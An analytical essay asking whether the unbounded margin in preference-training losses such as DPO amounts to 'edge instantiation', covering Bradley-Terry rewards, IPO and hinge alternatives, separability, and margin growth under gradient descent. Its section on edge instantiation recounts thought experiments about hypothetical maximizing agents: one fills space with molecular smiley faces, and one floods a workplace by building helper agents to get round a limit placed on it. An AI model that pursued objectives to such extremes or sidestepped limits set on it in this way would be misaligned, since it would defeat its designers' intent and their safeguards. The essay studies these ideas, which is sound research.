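# Whether unbounded preference margins amount to edge instantiation

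## Preference losses, edge instantiation and the argument that links them

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. People, or sometimes other models, compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Most methods do this with a logistic loss. A loss is a number that training lowers step by step, and this one falls whenever the score of the preferred answer rises relative to the score of the rejected one. However large the gap between the two scores already is, widening it lowers the loss a little further.

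People who write about the risks of advanced AI have long worried about open-ended objectives. They argue that an agent maximizing such an objective will often do so through some bizarre outcome that nobody had in mind, and they call this hypothesized tendency "edge instantiation". The unbounded margin in a preference loss looks like a small, mathematically tidy example of it. But the margin may just be a feature of a convenient formula, harmless because training always stops at some point. Judging between these readings requires a fairly exact understanding of both preference losses and edge instantiation.

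### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one preferred and one rejected. Developers ask for comparisons partly because raters are inconsistent when they give absolute scores, the reason given in the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are also often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

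A pair records only which answer won. To learn from it, developers need a link between winning and some underlying quality, and the usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward *r(x, y)*, a single number, and that the probability of a preference depends on the difference between two rewards:

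$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the judge is as likely to prefer one answer as the other. A difference of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance of being preferred, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%, but no finite difference gives 100%.

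Predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. A reward of 7 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rewards as identifiable "only up to prompt-dependent shifts".

A reward model is a network that learns these numbers from data. Developers typically start from a language model and add a final layer that outputs one score per answer. They then look for the settings under which the recorded judgements are most probable, which amounts to minimizing

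$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where *y_w* is the preferred answer (the winner) and *y_l* the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of 0 the loss is 0.69, at a margin of 2 it is 0.13, and at a margin of 5 it is below 0.01. This is ordinary logistic regression with reward differences as the input.

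### Training the language model against the reward

A reward model only scores answers. In the classic procedure a further stage trains the language model to earn high scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, starts with supervised fine-tuning, goes on to the reward model, and finishes with reinforcement learning against that reward model. The usual objective for the last step is

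$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The policy π is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the coefficient beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes the divergence of π from π_ref.

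Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto single high-reward answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem that, in the limiting case of no penalty, the optimum puts probability 1 on the one answer with the highest reward. That optimum is a corner of the space of probability distributions, so it is literally on an edge. The penalty keeps the optimum away from that corner if the rewards are finite.

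### How DPO folds the reward into the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. A reliable one is hard to train, and a bad one can do a lot of damage to the policy, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The derivation in the 2023 paper is short. It begins from the penalized objective above, which has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

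In words: take the reference model's probability for an answer, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale so that all the probabilities sum to 1. The rescaling constant *Z(x)* is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can afford to compute. But one can run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big)$$

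The awkward term, log *Z(x)*, depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the term cancels, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

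Computing the DPO loss requires only two language models and a preference pair, so developers can minimize it directly, without reinforcement learning. The implicit reward of an answer is β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to the answer. The DPO margin is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and the log-ratio margin is the DPO margin divided by β.

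A large margin on whole answers can come with only modest changes in the text, at least for a while. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a log-ratio margin of 20, so the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one have to rise by a factor of e²⁰, nearly half a billion. If each answer has 200 tokens (word pieces), changing the probability of each token by about 5% is enough to produce that rise.

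The DPO loss includes the reference model as a denominator and beta as a scale factor, but it has no KL term that separately penalizes moving away from the reference. The derivation gives the right distance from the reference only if the data determine finite rewards, and a single recorded win for each pair does not necessarily do that. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also points out that the implicit reward is undefined for an answer to which the reference model gives probability 0, and poorly calibrated where that probability is small.

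The gradient of the loss sets the direction and size of the push that each training step applies to a pair. For DPO, the push raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−margin). At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If the implicit rewards strongly favour the rejected answer, the weight approaches 1. At a margin of 5, it is about 0.007. The push therefore weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because a naive version without it could cause the model to degenerate in their experiments.

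DPO prompted many variants. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* compares the excitement of working on them in 2024 to that of working on reinforcement learning methods in 2025 and tool use in 2026. Many of these variants change the shape of the loss at large margins, which is the feature at issue here.

### Edge instantiation

The concept of edge instantiation comes from thought experiments about much more powerful systems. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an expected-utility maximizer is an agent that chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. *Edge instantiation*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, proposes that for most utility functions people might write down or teach, the maximum will lie at an edge of the solution space that is a "weird extreme" from a human point of view. The result may be a very unnatural instance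 of what the designers had in mind, or not an instance of it at all.

One of its examples began as a real suggestion. In early thinking about how to give AI systems good values, Bill Hibbard proposed the goal of making humans smile, which a system could learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, replied that a powerful maximizer would instead fill all the space it could reach with molecular smiley faces. The highest-scoring plan produces the most things that resemble smiles, and making each one as small as possible allows the most, so this outcome requires neither malice nor the misreading of an ambiguous order.

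The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general mechanism in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, optimization "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell was writing about decision-making. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, the danger is a system's ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means the expected utility of the outcomes.

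Arbital paraphrases the remark more strongly, as a tendency that covers *all* unconstrained aspects of a solution. Russell's "often" is worth keeping, because optimization doesn't push a variable toward any particular value if the variable has no connection to the objective. The size of a smiley face goes to an extreme because the objective counts faces, and a given amount of matter makes more faces if each one is smaller. Applying the remark to preference training requires finding a similar trade-off there.

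The second example is a version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Someone tells an agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to use four buckets of water and then shut down, but the agent floods the workplace. In the crudest version, the utility function increases with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than 4. The designers then add a rule that the agent may move no more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent obeys the rule but builds other agents that flood the workplace, so excluding one extreme has moved the maximum to a neighbouring extreme.

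A cleverer patch caps the utility. The agent gets 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so extra water is worth nothing. But an expected-utility maximizer can still keep trying to raise the probability that the cauldron is full, so its task remains open-ended despite the cap. Four buckets might leave the cauldron full with probability 99.9%, because something might malfunction or remove the water. Copies of the agent that keep refilling the cauldron could raise that to 99.99%.

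An agent could instead be built to accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999, but flooding the room passes that test too. Arbital argues that one maximizing step anywhere in the agent's thinking would then be enough to favour the flood, for instance if a subroutine that suggests plans happens to minimize its own use of disk space. An agent that accepts "good enough" plans might also decide that the easiest way to get one is to build a helper that maximizes. These problems are the basis for the claim that edge instantiation resists patches. The entry names three possible solutions: an agent that values everything people value, an agent whose optimization stays limited at every stage, or an agent that avoids large impacts in general. It described limited optimization and low impact as open problems when it was written.

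These claims are about advanced agents. The entry describes the problem as much less severe for weaker agents, partly because they cannot reach the strange solutions. It also assumes that a capable system need not act on what its designers meant, and that human values are too complicated to write down in full. Nobody has observed the molecular smiley faces, so the examples offer a pattern of reasoning, and its strength in other cases depends on how much of the pattern applies to them.

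### The argument for the resemblance

No essay on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where much of the debate about such thought experiments takes place, seems to make or deny the comparison in full for preference losses. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, which combines points that machine-learning researchers have made about the losses with points that alignment theorists have made about maximizers. It needs five premises.

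1. No finite margin minimizes the loss.
2. Training presses on far enough for this to matter.
3. What the loss leaves free goes to extremes.
4. Those extremes come about because they score high on a preference over outcomes.
5. Bounding the objective moves the problem without removing it.

If all five hold, a preference loss is edge instantiation at small scale. If some fail, it matters which.

The first premise corresponds to the cauldron agent's preference for 4,000 buckets over 4. A loss with this property is non-saturating, meaning that every increase in the margin lowers it further. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues argued that the KL constraint becomes less effective because the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and they proposed a quadratic loss with a fixed target margin instead. (This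 follows the summary in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024.) The premise also applies to reward models, but a reward model only outputs scores, so any extreme behaviour has to come from whatever optimizes against those scores.

The argument needs its second premise because the lack of a minimum does not determine how far training will lower the loss. The best support for this premise is the finding by Rafailov and colleagues in the 2024 paper that models trained with DPO and its relatives often get worse before completing one pass through the preference data. This is over-optimization, in which the training objective improves while true quality falls. The finding shows that harm can arrive early, but not that the open-ended margin causes it, and the fading gradient weight gives some reason to doubt that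 it does.

Several sources support the third premise by describing what the loss leaves unconstrained. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, point out that a margin-based loss specifies only the difference between the two answers and leaves the model's treatment of each one underspecified. Kyunghyun Cho's blog post *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …* adds that nothing in the loss makes the answers in the data more probable than an arbitrary string of text, which is an out-of-distribution answer, unlike anything in the preference data. *Robust preference optimization through reward model distillation* warns that there are "few natural brakes" against degenerate policies when the data have certain peculiarities.

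Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability that the answers in the data lose must go to other answers. This could be the trade-off that Russell's remark requires. But the premise as stated needs a loss that drives a model to extremes, and most of these papers argue only that the loss permits them.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. A utility function ranks outcomes in the world, whereas a preference loss ranks settings of a model by how well they fit recorded judgements. The smiley faces appear because a plan that contains more of them scores higher. If a model trained with DPO shifts probability onto gibberish, this may have happened only because the loss neither rewarded nor penalized the gibberish. That would be a malfunction, possibly a serious one, but the optimization would not have favored gibberish. Arbital locates the danger in any stage of a process that ranks solutions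 and picks very high-ranking ones, and a defender of the comparison could describe gradient descent, the procedure that lowers the loss, as such a stage. Much of the dispute is about whether that loose reading still counts as edge instantiation.

The last premise applies the patch-resistance claim to preference losses. A bounded-margin loss stops favouring larger margins beyond a set value, much as the capped utility function assigns no extra value to water beyond four buckets. If failures persisted under such losses, the result would resemble the cauldron example. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that the quadratic loss was less prone to over-optimization than DPO, but that in a toy problem it still moved probability onto out-of-distribution answers. However, persistent failures could have two explanations, which is a problem for the argument. The optimization pressure may have shifted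 elsewhere, as with the agent that chases 99.99%, or the unbounded margin may never have been the main cause.

### The opposing view

On the opposing view, the purpose of the loss is to get pairs in the right order, and the infinite margin is an artifact of the formula that finite training never reaches. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) describes the DPO objective as a smooth approximation to the 0-1 loss, which counts the pairs that the model orders wrongly. The 0-1 loss treats all positive margins alike, but it is useless for gradient-based training because a small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged. The logistic loss is a workable substitute, but its slope never reaches zero, so it always rewards a larger margin. Image classifiers and spam filters routinely use the same kind of loss, and few people would call a spam filter an expected-utility maximizer because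 of it.

Someone who holds this view can accept the first premise and reject the second. By the time a margin is large, the gradient on that pair is tiny, and developers stop training long before its effect could add up to much. The weak step is inferring that a margin is harmless because it never becomes infinite. A model can go wrong at a finite margin, and the formula can't determine how large a margin is safe.

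## Why the logistic preference loss has no finite optimum

The argument's first premise is that no finite margin minimizes the loss, which we can check mathematically. It holds for the preference data developers usually have, but fails for some data they could collect.

### The shape of the loss

As a function of the margin *m*, the loss on one pair is

$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

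The term e^(−m) shrinks as the margin grows but stays positive for every finite margin, so the loss approaches 0 but never reaches it. The slope of the loss is −σ(−m), and the gradient weight described earlier is the magnitude of this slope.

| Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

At large margins, the two columns agree because both are very close to e^(−m). The weights are per unit of margin and must be multiplied by beta to give weights per unit of log-ratio margin, as the comparison of losses in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows.

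The margin is unbounded, but the loss is bounded below. Moving the margin from 5 to infinity lowers the loss by only 0.0067, about 1% of the reduction from moving it from 0 to 5. The preference loss therefore has diminishing returns, unlike the crude cauldron agent, which gains as much from the four-thousandth bucket as from the fourth.

### Preferences that always go one way

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues worked out in 2023 what this implies for the trained policy. Suppose that every judge prefers answer *y* to answer *y′*. The Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite reward difference. In the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities is

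$$\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \exp\left(-\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

Infinity divided by any positive beta is still infinite, so the exponential is then 0 and the optimal policy never produces *y′*, however large beta is. Less extreme preferences weaken the penalty gradually.

On their analysis, the cause is the logarithm of the odds. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, both DPO and reinforcement learning against a reward model maximize an answer's average log-odds of winning, minus the KL penalty. Raising a winning probability from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Log-odds have no upper limit, so when an answer is already almost certain to win, tiny improvements in its winning probability can justify large departures from the reference model.

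Unanimity is a poor guide to how much better an answer is. Judges might all prefer the version of a paragraph without a spelling mistake, although the mistake hardly matters. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* points out that the beta in the DPO loss is the KL coefficient divided by the amount of noise in the annotators' judgements, which the usual derivation sets to 1. If the noise is close to 0, a small reward difference is enough to produce a unanimous verdict, but with the noise fixed at 1, the same verdict implies an infinite difference. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also notes that ordinary DPO uses the direction of a preference but not its strength.

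A small sample of labels is often unanimous, even though real preferences seldom are. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a pair of answers, one of which is truly preferred 80% of the time. If annotators label the pair only once, the data will show a 100% preference for one answer, and one time in five it will be the less preferred one. Three labels all agree 52% of the time, and five labels 33% of the time. Whenever all the labels agree, the loss has no finite optimum, and the policy that fits the data best gives the answer nobody chose a probability of 0, whatever the value of beta. The problem should be especially common for language models, because the possible prompts and answers far outnumber those in any dataset.

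In some domains the labels are one-sided by design. Developers who train a model on mathematics often pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, and *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies the 2023 argument to such pairs. It adds that correct and incorrect solutions tend to share many tokens, so suppressing the incorrect one can damage the model more generally. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) says that preferences are deterministic "in most cases". This is too strong a claim about human opinion, but it is about right for datasets with one label per pair.

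Separate reward models share this infinite optimum, although in practice they tend to stop well short of it.

### When the optimum is finite

Suppose instead that many annotators label the same pair and a fraction *p* of them prefer the first answer. The average loss now has two terms, as in the population version of the DPO loss that Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse:

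$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(m) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

The second term grows with the margin. The slope of the whole expression is σ(m) − p, which is 0 when the predicted probability equals the observed one:

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With 80% agreement, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39. That margin rises to 2.20 with 90% agreement and 4.60 with 99%. The loss also no longer approaches 0. With 80% agreement its minimum is 0.50, and raising the margin past 1.39 increases it.

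A finite optimum can still be far from the reference model. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 1.39 requires a log-ratio margin of 13.9, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about a million.

Label smoothing has the same effect without any extra labels. The developer trains as if each recorded preference had a small probability of being wrong, say 10%, which puts *p* at 0.9 and the best margin at 2.20. Disagreement between groups of people can also keep the margin finite if developers pool the groups' labels. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) considers datasets in which different groups answer the same prompts and may favour different responses. If developers add the group's name to the prompt, as Ramesh and colleagues do, each group has its own version of the prompt, and the conflict may disappear along with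 the finite optimum.

With more than two answers, comparisons can also conflict in a cycle, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. The estimated rewards are finite and unique (up to a shared constant) if and only if the arrows form a path from every answer to every other. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) credits this 1957 condition to Ford, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) also states that it is necessary and sufficient.

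If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the optimal rewards are finite and equal, so DPO would leave the reference model unchanged. If A beats both B and C and never loses, nothing limits its reward. A finite optimum requires every answer, and every group of answers short of the full set, to lose at least once to an answer outside it. As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, it isn't enough for the comparisons to link all the answers.

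A typical preference dataset fails this test for almost every prompt. Two answers and one label give a single arrow, with no path back. Two samples from a language model rarely match word for word, so a pair seldom recurs by chance. Developers could pay several annotators to judge each pair, but the same budget would then cover fewer prompts. Having more answers per prompt doesn't necessarily help, because if a judge scores the answers and the developers turn the scores into pairs, the answer with the highest score never loses.

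### What shared parameters change

All this assumes that training can adjust each answer's reward freely. But a language model uses the same weights to compute the probabilities of all answers, so raising the margin on one pair can lower it on another.

Ramesh and colleagues describe a simple case in which developers train only the model's last layer. Let φ(x, y) stand for the features that the frozen layers compute for an answer and θ for the weights of the last layer. If the reference model is uniform, the loss on a pair becomes

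$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big\langle \phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l),\; \theta \big\rangle\Big)$$

When the reward is linear in θ, minimizing the logistic preference loss is logistic regression on feature differences. If some θ gives every pair a positive margin, the data are linearly separable. Doubling that θ doubles every margin and lowers every loss, and this can be repeated indefinitely, so no finite θ minimizes the loss. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* makes the same connection between separability and the lack of a finite optimum for the classical model, which is a special case of logistic regression.

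If no θ orders all the pairs correctly, the optimum can be finite even when annotators labeled each pair only once. Suppose length is the only feature, the longer answer wins in three pairs and loses in a fourth, and the difference in length is the same in all four. The best weight on length gives the first three pairs a margin of ln 3, about 1.10, and the fourth a margin of −1.10. Even if the four prompts are unrelated, the loss is the same as for a single pair with three votes for the longer answer and one for the shorter.

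A large model has many more features for telling the pairs apart. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, extend the regression picture to all of a model's weights by approximating each margin as a linear function of the change in the weights. This gives a logistic regression with one feature per parameter. They then assume that the data are separable, in which case the margins can grow without limit.

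The assumption is plausible for a big model and a modest dataset. If the pairs' feature vectors are linearly independent, some change in the weights gives every pair a margin of exactly 1. Independence is possible only if parameters outnumber pairs, and even Sasaki and Sato's smallest model, GPT-2 Small, has 124 million parameters. The linear approximation is harder to accept, because it is accurate near the starting weights and an infinite margin requires moving infinitely far from them. Sasaki and Sato's analysis therefore gives good reason to think that nothing near the starting weights stops the margins from growing, but we can infer much less from it about what happens further out.

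*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) also treats strictly separable finite datasets, where the logistic loss again drives the margins to infinity. Developers can prevent this with a penalty on the size of the weights. In the linear case, such a penalty always restores a finite optimum, because it grows without limit as the weights grow, while the loss can fall by at most 0.69 per pair from its starting value.

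So the first premise is true of the logistic loss on its own when the data are separable, which is probably normal for a large model and a dataset with one label per pair.

### Losses with a target margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed to replace the log-odds of winning with the winning probability itself. Since this can't exceed 1, the KL penalty always has something finite to balance against. The resulting method is identity preference optimization (IPO). If *h* is the log-ratio margin, its loss is

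$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

(The coefficient that plays the role of β is written τ in the paper.) The target margin comes from counting each pair twice, with a target of 1/β for the recorded order and 0 for the reverse order. The loss is lowest halfway between the two. At β = 0.1, that is a log-ratio margin of 5, or a DPO margin of 0.5. The loss penalizes overshooting this margin as much as falling short by the same amount.

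For a pair with many labels, the best margins under the two losses are as follows, both in units of the DPO margin:

| Agreement among annotators | Logistic loss (DPO) | Squared loss (IPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no finite value | 0.50 |

SLiC-HF, short for sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback, is another alternative from 2023. Mohri and Zhong describe it as in effect a hinge loss on probability ratios, which one can write as

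$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max\left(0,\; \delta - \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The hinge loss falls in a straight line until the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities reaches the target δ, and beyond that it is exactly 0. Training therefore stops raising the log-ratio at δ but, unlike with IPO, does not lower it if the model overshoots. The hinge loss is also less sensitive to disagreement, because any majority, however slim, puts the best log-ratio at δ. The logistic loss looks like a hinge with its corner rounded off, and because of that rounding it never becomes flat.

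The 2023 paper illustrates the difference between DPO and IPO with bandit problems, which have no prompt and only a few possible answers, so a policy is a short list of probabilities. In the simplest problem, there are two answers, the first always wins, and the reference policy is uniform. DPO's optimum gives the first answer a probability of 1 for every beta. IPO's optimum gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.99 at a beta of 0.1, 0.62 at a beta of 1, and close to 0.5 when beta is very large. IPO can therefore favor the first answer almost as strongly as DPO does, but the developer controls how strongly by choosing beta.

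A second example uses three answers and one label per pair: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy with three adjustable numbers for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. DPO always converged on A alone, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when beta was large. Ford's condition predicts the DPO result, since no arrow leads back to A.

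The paper's third example is meant to show that DPO drives the probability of an answer that never wins to 0. This is true of an answer that appears in the data and only loses. However, the dataset as printed contains A beating B and B beating A, and no comparison that involves C. The margin between A and B doesn't depend on C's parameter, so neither loss gives that parameter any gradient, and the fall in C's probability that the paper reports can't come from those two comparisons.

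A final example has four answers with known winning probabilities. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. At a beta of 0.1, IPO reportedly chose the fourth answer and DPO the first, which the paper attributes to the 99% figure. DPO's choice is difficult to derive by hand. If every pair appears equally often, the logistic optimum is finite and ranks answers by their total wins, which would also put the fourth answer on top. The result may depend on how the experiment sampled its pairs. The two simpler examples are better supported, and they are more relevant to the missing optimum because this example can have a finite one.

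Mohri and Zhong think the bigger problem is too little pressure for a margin. They consider two answers so similar that every model in some class gives them nearly the same score. The logistic loss on that pair is about 0.69 for every model in the class, so a model can come very close to the lowest achievable loss and still order the answers wrongly. They conclude that training has to require a definite gap between the scores, and they propose one that shrinks for near-synonyms so that the model doesn't have to learn spurious differences.

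The paper's abstract claims more than the proof shows when it says that minimizing such a loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. A wrongly ordered pair has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, so a loss near 0 guarantees the right order on nearly all the training pairs. The proof also needs a limit on how far any model in the class can separate the two answers. In the linear case above, unlimited weights could turn any difference between the answers' features, however slight, into a large margin. Still, the result is a reminder that pushing for larger margins serves a purpose, and that a badly chosen target can do harm too.

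### When a finite optimum is still a bad one

If the logistic loss has a finite minimizer, then DPO and reinforcement learning with the corresponding reward model have the same optimal policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove this even for preferences that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. To exclude infinite rewards, they assume that a minimizer exists.

At that shared optimum, the rejected answer can still be more probable than the preferred one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, stress that the DPO margin measures improvement over the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer e³⁰ times as probable as the preferred one. With 80% agreement and a beta of 0.1, the optimal log-ratio margin is 13.9, so the rejected answer is still about e¹⁶ times as probable. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue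 different objectives in such cases, but by their own formula the RLHF optimum also makes the rejected answer more probable.

With a single label and no finite optimum, DPO would keep increasing the margin, and the preferred answer would become more likely than the rejected one once the margin passed 3. IPO's target at the same beta is a margin of 0.5, which is far too small for that. DPO does better in this example, although Yang and colleagues warn that its shrinking gradient makes the last part of the increase slow.

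Gopalan and colleagues identify a different problem, which persists even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over answers. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and answers, so its implicit rewards usually can't express the true reward function, which makes DPO a misspecified estimator. DPO then finds the expressible reward function that best reproduces the preference probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The answer can therefore depend heavily on which comparisons the developers collected.

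Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter θ. The answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so the policy can make the first answer more likely only by making the second, which is the best, less likely. The policy starts out uniform, and nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, with the first winning 73% of them. DPO fits that rate by raising θ. With beta at 10, the probability of the first answer rises from 33% to about 37%, that of the best answer falls to 30%, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.97. If most of the comparisons had been between the first two answers, θ would have moved the other way.

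At this optimum, the margin on the pair that dominates the data is only 1. A preference loss can therefore reverse an ordering and lower the average reward without pushing any margin toward infinity, so a bad result from DPO is not by itself evidence that the unbounded margin caused it.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each answer in the data to make up for what the policy can't express. In one test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The original model scored 25.4%, DPO raised this to 27.1%, and AuxDPO to 39.3%. AuxDPO keeps the logistic loss, which suggests that a better fit can help even without a target margin. But the extra numbers can also absorb part of the margin the policy would otherwise have to produce, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the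 effect of the better fit from that of the absorbed margin.

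## How fast the margin grows and which solution training approaches

On separable preference data, training that never stopped would push every margin toward infinity. The argument's second premise requires more than that, because a margin can grow so slowly that it is still small when training stops. How large it gets depends on both the loss and the algorithm that minimizes it.

### One pair on its own

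Suppose training adjusts the margin *m* of a single pair directly, starting from 0. Gradient flow is an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under it, the margin rises at a speed equal to the pair's gradient weight, or training pressure:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^m and integrating from *m* = 0 at *t* = 0 gives

$$m + e^{m} = t + 1$$

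The exponential soon dwarfs the other term on the left, so the margin ends up close to the logarithm of the time.

| Margin | Time needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 152 |
| 10 | about 22,000 |
| 15 | about 3.3 million |

A margin of 10 takes about 145 times as long to reach as a margin of 5 because, although the target is unbounded, the force that increases the margin fades exponentially as the margin grows. A finite target doesn't necessarily make this force weaker. A hinge loss with a target of 10 would push at a constant strength of 1 and reach the target in 10 units of time.

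The learning rate sets the unit of time, so only the ratios in the table carry over to real training. If training adjusts the log-ratio margin, beta scales both the gradient and the resulting margin, so reaching a given margin takes 100 times as long at a beta of 0.1 as at a beta of 1, unless the developer raises the learning rate.

### The direction that training settles on

With many pairs and a linear model, the weights have a direction as well as a size. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to both when gradient descent minimizes a logistic loss on separable data. After *t* steps the weights are

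$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \|w\|^2 \;\text{ subject to }\; \langle w, x_n\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every } n$$

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. For preference data, x_n is the difference between the features of the two answers in pair *n*. The vector ŵ is the shortest set of weights that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. Its direction is that of the maximum-margin separator, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length.

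The pairs with the smallest margins determine this direction because the other pairs' contributions to the updates shrink sooner. A pair with a margin of 5 contributes about 147 times as much as one with a margin of 10. Eventually nearly all of each update comes from the smallest-margin pairs, called the support vectors, and their total contribution becomes much larger than the initial weights.

The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the distance between the current direction and the final one shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example going from a thousand to a million.

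Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained without regularization on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the norm of the last layer's weights rose only from 20.3 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images improved slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the held-out loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. They attribute this increase to the larger weights, which make the model more confident about the images it still gets wrong.

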